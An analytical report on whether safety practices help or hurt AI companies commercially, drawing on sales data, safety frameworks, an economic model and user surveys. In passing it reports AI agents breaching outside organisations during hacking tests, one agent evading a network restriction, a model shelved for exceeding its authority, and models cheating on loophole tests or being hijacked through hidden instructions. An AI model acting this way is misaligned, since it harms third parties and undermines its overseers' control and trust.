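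AI companies will apparently match a rival's safeguard even if it is moderately expensive, at least when the danger is as grave as a biological attack. Filters against bioweapons take computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, which annoys paying customers. Anthropic says it introduced them at reasonable cost, and OpenAI adopted similar ones.

Customers force quick changes when a problem affects them directly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because users complained that it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. They could see the flattery in their own conversations, where they could not have seen weak safeguards against misuse.

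### Adult content at OpenAI

Grok's popularity for sexual content gave competitors a reason to relax their own rules, and OpenAI planned to do so. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI postponed the launch beyond December.

Altman's reasons were that OpenAI wanted to treat adults like adults and that it now had better ways to handle the concerns about users' mental health that had led it to make ChatGPT restrictive. He didn't mention Grok. Competition may have played a part, since xAI had introduced its sexualised companions three months earlier, but OpenAI's plan came before the image scandal that brought Grok a rush of downloads in January.

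OpenAI's plan was also milder than what xAI had done. OpenAI tied it to age checks, and although the plan would have loosened a content rule, it would not have let users edit photographs to undress real people.

### Pauses and a shelved model in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their models attacked other organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

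Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The company then stopped its external hacking tests and suspended for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares this response with OpenAI's.

OpenAI stopped more work in September, pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within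 what it was authorised to do.

Most of the victims of these incidents were neither employees nor customers of the AI companies, but the companies still changed their safety rules. This is evidence that an AI company may restrain itself even if its customers don't leave. Fear of lawsuits and regulation may have contributed, as may alarm among the staff.

OpenAI had both commercial and ethical reasons to shelve the model, even if no customer had asked for stricter safeguards against misuse. An agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous to other people, and it is also a bad product because a business can't safely give it access to email or payments.

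Both companies paused without waiting for their rivals, but the pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work. They may therefore not contradict Anthropic's argument from February that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic had been worried about a much longer halt, in which competitors would have time to overtake it.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a more lasting arrangement, with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. None of these steps involved customers. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators and that Altman pledged to match it.

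Altman's pledge is the fastest clear example of a rival agreeing to match the safety leader. It followed a public appeal, and Altman said he made it because he agreed on the need to control the pace. The pledge will matter less than whether OpenAI gives its evaluators as much access as Anthropic does.

### What the law now requires

Laws now require some safety documentation, whether or not customers value it. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has an equivalent, and xAI revised its framework to comply with the Californian law. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

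Under these rules, developers of the most advanced models have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund add that California requires quarterly reports on such risks and that the EU's code calls for safety and security reports. A company can no longer save money by skipping this work unless it breaks the law or stays out of those markets.

Anthropic's example had some influence on these laws. The company says that voluntary frameworks helped shape them, as do Williams and Freund, so a practice that began with the safety leader eventually became compulsory for xAI. This is a kind of race to the top that went through legislatures, and it is more dependable than waiting for customers to switch.

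The laws require a developer to have a framework and publish it, but the developer largely chooses its own thresholds, which leaves it a lot of freedom over how strict to be. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary policies, and the most burdensome promises are in the voluntary ones. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its commitment to pause even though California's law was already in force.

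### The changes compared

The table below lists the main changes in order. Changes are labeled "looser" or "stricter" when the company did not present them as a response to a rival. No company gave losing customers to a safer competitor as a reason for a change.

| Company | Change | Direction | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | Published their first safety frameworks | Upward | December 2023 to February 2025 | Managing severe risks from advanced models |
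| Anthropic | Broadened its permission to relax safeguards | Downward, if rivals lack equivalent ones | October 2024 | Another developer might reach dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI | Added reports on safeguards similar to Anthropic's | Upward | April 2025 | Experience, and frameworks from other companies |
| OpenAI | Added its clause on less careful rivals | Downward, under four conditions; no known use | April 2025 | A rival's release would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce risk |
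| OpenAI | Removed persuasion from its framework | Looser | April 2025 | Persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm |
| OpenAI | Announced erotica for verified adults | Looser; postponed | October 2025 | Treating adults like adults |
| xAI | Revised its framework | Stricter in some respects | December 2025 | Compliance with California's law |
| Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause | Downward | February 2026 | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front |
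| Anthropic | Promised to try to equal rivals' better safeguards | Upward, if the cost is similar | February 2026 | Avoiding a race to the bottom |
| OpenAI | Paused some training and tool use | Stricter | August and September 2026 | Its agents had attacked or contacted outside systems |
| Anthropic | Paused riskier training environments | Stricter | August 2026 | Its models had breached other organisations during tests |
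| OpenAI | Pledged to accept outside evaluators | Upward | September 2026 | Agreement with Amodei on controlling the pace |
| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Stricter | September 2026 | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

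## How far the cases isolate the effect of safety on sales

None of the companies that changed their safety rules gave lost customers as the reason. Customers may still have avoided products with weak safeguards without any company admitting it, and if so, the effect should appear in sales figures. It is hard to isolate in DeepSeek's and xAI's figures, because in every case something else that affects sales changed at about the same time.

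| | DeepSeek R1's launch, January 2025 | DeepSeek after tests and bans, 2025–26 | Grok 4 and the antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safety documentation? | Yes | Partly; a safety report came out in September 2025 | Yes, for six weeks | Possibly; the EU is examining whether X owed it a risk assessment |
| Weak safeguards in the model? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for images |
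| No working safety framework? | None published | None published | Only a draft | Published, with few firm limits |
| Could buyers see the weakness? | Hardly | Only if they followed the test results | Yes, in the posts | Yes |
| Who suffered the harm? | Possible victims of misuse | Possible victims of misuse; companies whose agents attackers could hijack | People the posts insulted | Women and children in the pictures |
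| What else affected demand? | Free access, strong reasoning, news coverage | Better rival models, bans over data and security | A stronger model, promotion on X | Promotion on X, legal adult content, publicity |
| Usage | 16 million downloads in 18 days | Share of web visits fell from 6% to 3.4% | Daily downloads nearly quadrupled in three days | US daily-user share rose from 12% to 15.2%, then fell |
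| Revenue | Unknown | Unknown | Daily app revenue more than quadrupled | Subscriptions rose; X's advertising fell |

Buyers have the most reason to leave when they can see a weakness and it harms them personally. None of these cases is a clear example. In both Grok cases, buyers could easily see what had gone wrong, but it mostly harmed other people. Hijacked agents harm the company that uses them, but few buyers would have known how easily DeepSeek's agents could be hijacked unless they had read the US government's test results. The leak of DeepSeek chat histories comes closer, but it was a failure of data security rather than of the model's safeguards.

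### Why growth does not show that weak safety was free

A company can grow quickly and still lose customers over weak safeguards, if it would have grown even faster with better ones. The effect of weak safety is the difference between the company's actual market share and the share it would have had with full safeguards. Nobody can observe the second share, so any estimate of the effect depends on a guess about it.

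Grok's share of daily users in the United States rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year, but this does not show whether weak safeguards helped or hurt, because the share it would have reached with full safeguards is unknown. If that share would have been 17%, weak safeguards lowered Grok's share by 1.8 percentage points, or about a tenth of its potential users. If it would have been only 12%, they raised Grok's share by 3.2 points.

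Both guesses are plausible. Grok's share was 12% in December 2025, just before the image scandal gave it so much publicity. But about four-fifths of its users were men, and Grok might have attracted more women if it hadn't undressed women in photographs. Claude's growth is just as hard to interpret. Its share might have risen less without Anthropic's reputation for safety, or more if it had refused fewer requests.

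The comparison also depends on whether "with full safeguards" includes the time needed for testing. If xAI could have released the same model on the same day with better safeguards, the difference in sales would reflect what customers wanted. In practice, testing delays a release, which can also reduce sales. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1, so two months of testing would have put R1 into a market with a newer competitor. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, warns that companies that delay a release for testing risk losing market share to less cautious rivals. Executives have to worry about this loss, but it isn't evidence that customers dislike safe products.

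Restrictions that apply in only one country could provide better evidence. By October 2026, xAI had stopped people in Britain from making pornography with Grok's image tools. If use then fell in Britain but not in Ireland, the difference would roughly show how much use the permissive features had attracted. Apptopia's share figures for Grok cover the United States, so they can't be used for this comparison. An AI company could get better evidence still by giving stricter filters to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half stayed. That would measure how users react to refusals, but not to a scandal.

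### The unsafe models that failed

People discuss DeepSeek and Grok because they succeeded. Suppose 20 companies release models with weak safeguards and two of the models become popular, while 20 others release models with strong safeguards and four become popular. Weak safeguards have then halved a company's chance of success, from 20% to 10%. But someone who looks only at the two popular models with weak safeguards may conclude that weak safeguards do no commercial harm.

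Careful companies that failed are missing from these cases too, so the bias could run in either direction. Without a list of all the models released in a given period, successful or not, we can't tell which group did better.

Even a full list of models would leave gaps in the evidence. Outside researchers have little reason to test a chatbot that nobody uses, so if it has weak safeguards, they may never be discovered. Some unsafe models are also never released. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, so there will be no sales figures to show whether customers would have minded its faults.

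### Why buyers may not punish harm to others

Economists usually explain why a market might not reward safeguards against misuse by treating the harm as an externality. Bengio and colleagues argue that AI companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace, and that many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties. Their example is fake intimate imagery, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product.

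The same reasoning applies to customers. If a filter prevented $100 of harm to strangers but cost a user $1 in wrongly refused requests, society would gain $99, but a user who thinks only of himself would choose the chatbot without it. For some of Grok's users in January 2026, the conflict was greater because the safeguard would have blocked what they had come to do.

Some buyers care about harm to strangers. Claude's rise in the app stores after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is probably an example, since few of the people who installed it had much to fear personally from autonomous weapons. So externalities explain why customer pressure for safety might be weak, but they don't imply that there is none.

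Buyers who do care about safety may lack the information to act on it. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know what safety problems arose in training and how their models performed in internal tests, but keep much of this private. Some of this secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting intellectual property, but it leaves buyers with little to judge by except scandals and reputation.

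Governments can use fines or liability for damages to make a company pay for the harm it causes others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses taxes as a remedy and lists catastrophic risk among AI's possible externalities. Liability for AI is uncertain because the developer, the company that builds a product on the model, and the user share responsibility, and victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice. The open cases against xAI may settle some of these questions.

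### A model of who pays for safety

Economic theory can isolate the effect of safety, which sales figures can't do, because the theorist decides what stays constant. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much a profit-seeking company would spend on safety if one provider sold access to its AI model to several competing firms.

Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelled bookings, which damages the agency's reputation. The provider suffers no direct loss from such accidents. The companies make their decisions in this order:

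1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm chooses how much further safety training to do itself.
4. The firms compete for consumers by deciding how much to produce.

The link between safety and money is a formula for a firm's cost per unit, *c*:

*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^β, where *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ

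*N* is the total amount of useful safety training, *n* is the provider's contribution and *k* is the firm's own. *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents when the model has only its baseline training. A higher β means extra training reduces accidents faster. Because ρ is between 0 and 1, the provider's general training is worth less to a travel agency than training on the agency's own data.

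Each firm weighs the accidents it would avoid against the price of training, λ. It does best by aiming for this level:

*N*\* = (β*bA* / λ)^(1/(1+β))

*A* is the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises. If the provider's training falls short of *N*\*, the firm makes up the difference; otherwise it does nothing.

Competition raises *A*. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. Each agency therefore does more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit, even though it cares only about money.

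The effect can be large. The figures below come from applying Tsoy's formulas to invented values, with product similarity set to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and β set to 1.

| Number of competing firms | Safety training each firm aims for | Level that would maximise the industry's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

Firms always aim for more safety than they would agree on as a cartel, and the gap widens as competitors are added. But each firm also aims for less safety as competitors are added, because it sells less and so gains less from a safer model. The claim that competition raises safety spending is therefore true relative to a cartel, but adding competitors can still reduce safety.

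The provider's safety training helps every firm, but the provider gets back only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it charges a flat fee, bargaining gives it half the gains, with ρ at 0.5, and the firms also train the model themselves. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but each one bargains separately.

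In that example, the firms make up the whole shortfall, so their finished products are no less safe but cost more to make safe. The provider's own model still has weaker safeguards, which matters for anyone who uses it without a careful firm in between, as most Grok users do.

### What regulation changes in the model

A regulator could set a minimum safety level for the firms' finished products. This would change nothing if the minimum were below the firms' existing level. If it were higher, they would raise their level to meet it, and the provider would do at least as much training as before. The regulator could also audit the provider's model. The firms might then cut back their own training, but never by enough to make the finished product less safe.

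In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation could make AI less safe. Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the earlier result to that model's simpler treatment of costs and to its not modelling competition and bargaining directly. In Tsoy's model, strict rules still reduce profits, and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines for accidents also increase safety but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both safety and profits but cost the government money.

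Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider would achieve nothing in this model, because the provider would raise its fees to recover the money. Adding new liability usually helps if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the business less profitable, which gives everyone less reason to invest in it.

Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. The laws in California and the EU fall short of this because they let developers choose most of their own thresholds.

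### Which cases fit the model

Anthropic's sales to businesses best fit the claim that safety helps sales. Many companies that buy Claude would suffer if its output embarrassed them in front of their own customers, so selling to them gives a provider a reason to invest in reliability and security.

Tsoy's economic model partly fits DeepSeek's open weights. A bank that rents R1 from an American host and buys its own filters does what firms in Tsoy's model do when the provider has done too little on safety. In an extension of Tsoy's model, firms that use open weights generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider earns fees by improving the AI model for all of them.

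The consumer apps hardly fit Tsoy's assumptions. xAI supplies Grok to phone users without another firm in between, and the main victims of Grok's images were not customers. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, but users who wanted sexualised images of real people would have found a safer Grok much less useful.

Another extension of Tsoy's model covers several competing providers. Competition lowers the fees they can charge but leaves everyone's safety spending unchanged. This result is not evidence against the race to the top that Anthropic claims, because the extension pairs providers with firms before anyone invests in safety, so a provider can't win customers by being safer.

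Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors, such as toxic language and bad advice. Anthropic's safety framework is mostly about the risks that Tsoy's model excludes.

### What users would give up for safety

Surveys and choice experiments avoid some of the problems with sales figures, because a researcher can change one feature of a product and keep the rest the same. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, did this with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each person made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option to choose neither. The plans differed in price, whether staff could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

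From these choices, Zou calculated that users would pay $11.20 a month to stop people from reading their conversations, more than for either of the other protections and over half the price of a $20 ChatGPT subscription. The plans were hypothetical, so nobody paid anything, and people in such experiments often say they would pay more than they actually would.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. This guarantee was perfect, unlike any real company's privacy promise. The average bid was close to the protection's theoretical value, and people who used the personalised AI tended to bid too much.

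Both experiments are about protecting the buyer. A small survey about energy use is closer to testing concern for externalities, since a chatbot's energy consumption mostly affects other people. In *From Perception to Action* (2026), 84.4% of 77 respondents wanted chatbots to use less energy, but only 39.0% would choose a more efficient model if it performed worse. Another 31.2% would not, and the rest were unsure. If people feel similarly about misuse, many who say they want a safer chatbot would not accept one that performs worse.

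Some users want fewer safeguards. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, content filtering was the second most common frustration, mentioned by 15.3%, after made-up answers at 22.4%. Grok's users rated lack of censorship higher as a reason for choosing their chatbot than users of any other chatbot did. But their overall satisfaction was middling, at 3.50 compared with 3.78 for DeepSeek's users. Permissiveness seems to attract some people to Grok without making them especially satisfied with it.

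Trust may help a company win paying customers. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something each month for an AI agent, with an odds ratio of 1.52, which would raise a 50% chance of paying to about 60%. Trust did not significantly affect how much they would pay. But the study measured trust in AI generally, and someone may trust AI because it gives good answers, without thinking about misuse.

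Zou also asked which companies people trusted. Among those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, and 66% put it above Gemini. But this reputation hardly extends beyond Claude's own users:

| Chatbot | Ranked in the top three for trust by its users | By people who knew of it but had never used it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 76% | 41% |
| ChatGPT | About 78%, calculated from the gap | 54% |
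| Gemini | – | 60% |

Zou concludes that companies like Anthropic earn trust when people use their products. But the figures would look the same if people who already trusted Claude were more likely to try it. In either case, people who have never used Claude trust it less than they trust ChatGPT or Gemini, which counts against the idea that a reputation for safety attracts new customers.

A future experiment could offer users a plan that reliably refuses to help strangers commit crimes but costs slightly more or mistakenly refuses a few more requests. The race to the top depends on users preferring such a plan, and this experiment would test that preference much more directly than a question about privacy can.

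### How often people switch

Customers can put pressure on an AI company only if they are willing to leave it. Apptopia found that 86% of Americans who used chatbot apps in the second quarter of 2026 used only one, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. An app counted only if the person opened it at least five times in a month.

People who rely on one chatbot may stay with Grok after a scandal out of habit, not because they approve of it. But those who do switch probably take nearly all of their use to the new app, so each lost customer matters more to the company than if people divided their time between several chatbots.

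People who try a rival chatbot often don't switch to it. Grok users who downloaded Claude or ChatGPT, for example, then spent more time in Grok. Apptopia thinks most people need only one chatbot because the products are very similar and companies quickly copy each other's improvements. If so, a difference in safety could decide which one people choose, but many users may not think any difference is worth the trouble of switching.

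In Zou's survey, by contrast, four in five users had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different assistants as their main one for different tasks. These figures differ from Apptopia's partly because Zou asked about tasks, while Apptopia counted how often people opened phone apps. Someone who writes code with Claude on a laptop and asks ChatGPT everything else on a phone would count as using two assistants in Zou's survey but only one in Apptopia's data.

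Many people who try Grok or DeepSeek do not make it their main assistant. In the month before Zou's survey, 19.9% of respondents had used Grok, but only 1.8% used it for most of their tasks. The corresponding figures were 9.7% and 0.6% for DeepSeek, and 34.1% and 7.0% for Claude. Claude did much better in coding, where a third of users chose it first, which supports the view that people pick an assistant for what it does well.

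Inertia can explain why existing users stayed with Grok through a scandal. But hundreds of thousands of people downloaded Grok for the first time in July 2025 or January 2026, and inertia can't explain their choice because they had no habit of using it.

### Safety grades beside growth

With enough companies, researchers could check whether the safer ones grow faster. The main attempt to grade them on one scale is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the results for six of the companies alongside their growth in 2026.

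| Company | Grade and score, out of 4.3 | Previous grade | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Claude's daily-user share rose from 1.4% to 14.9%, January to September |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | ChatGPT's daily-user share fell from 41.8% to 30.7%, January to September |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Gemini's web visits rose by over 19% in January |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | Meta AI became the second-largest US chatbot app |
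| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Grok's daily-user share fell from 15.2% to 8.7%, January to June, or to about 10.2% without Meta AI, which Apptopia added to the group in between |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | Share of web visits fell from 3.7% to 3.4%, January to September |

Growth only partly matched safety grades. The best-graded company grew fastest, which is consistent with a race to the top, but Meta grew with a D+, and OpenAI lost a larger fraction of its share than DeepSeek, which had an F.

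Four of these companies have figures for the change in their share. From most to least growth, they are Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and xAI. Nine of the 24 possible orders match the order of the grades at least as well as this one, so a match this good would happen more than a third of the time even if safety had no effect on growth. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because DeepSeek's figure is for web visits and the others are for apps.

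Even a perfect match between safety grades and sales would be weak evidence that safety affects sales. The companies with the best grades also have some of the most capable models and a lot of money. They can use that money to hire safety researchers, so growth could improve a company's safety grade, rather than safety driving growth. To separate these causes, one would need to compare companies with equally good models and very different safety practices, and there are hardly any such pairs among the nine companies.

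The grades are also a loose measure of what customers might care about. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that they don't certify how safely a given model behaves. They cover whistleblower protection, positions on legislation and military work, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. xAI and DeepSeek did not answer it, but the reviewers also had more substantial complaints about both companies. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no published safety framework at DeepSeek.

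The French company Mistral scored lowest of the nine companies, at 0.33, and Zou's survey of eight assistants did not include one from Mistral. Mistral may be an example of the selection problem, as a company whose poor safety grades drew little attention because it had no consumer boom.

The Future of Life Institute hopes to change companies' incentives by making their safety practices easy to compare. A newer project, the Frontier Hazard Tracker by the AI safety company Gray Swan, compares the behaviour of individual models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, also hopes for a "race to the top".

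The tracker's early results rank the companies differently from the institute's grades. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with hidden instructions, which worked in 2.3% of cases, but another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated on 62.8% of tasks in a test of whether models exploit loopholes. Grok 4.7 cheated on 50.9%, Anthropic's best models on 4.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 0.8%. Anthropic has the best overall safety grade, but a business worried about hijacking would choose Google, and one worried about cheating would choose OpenAI.
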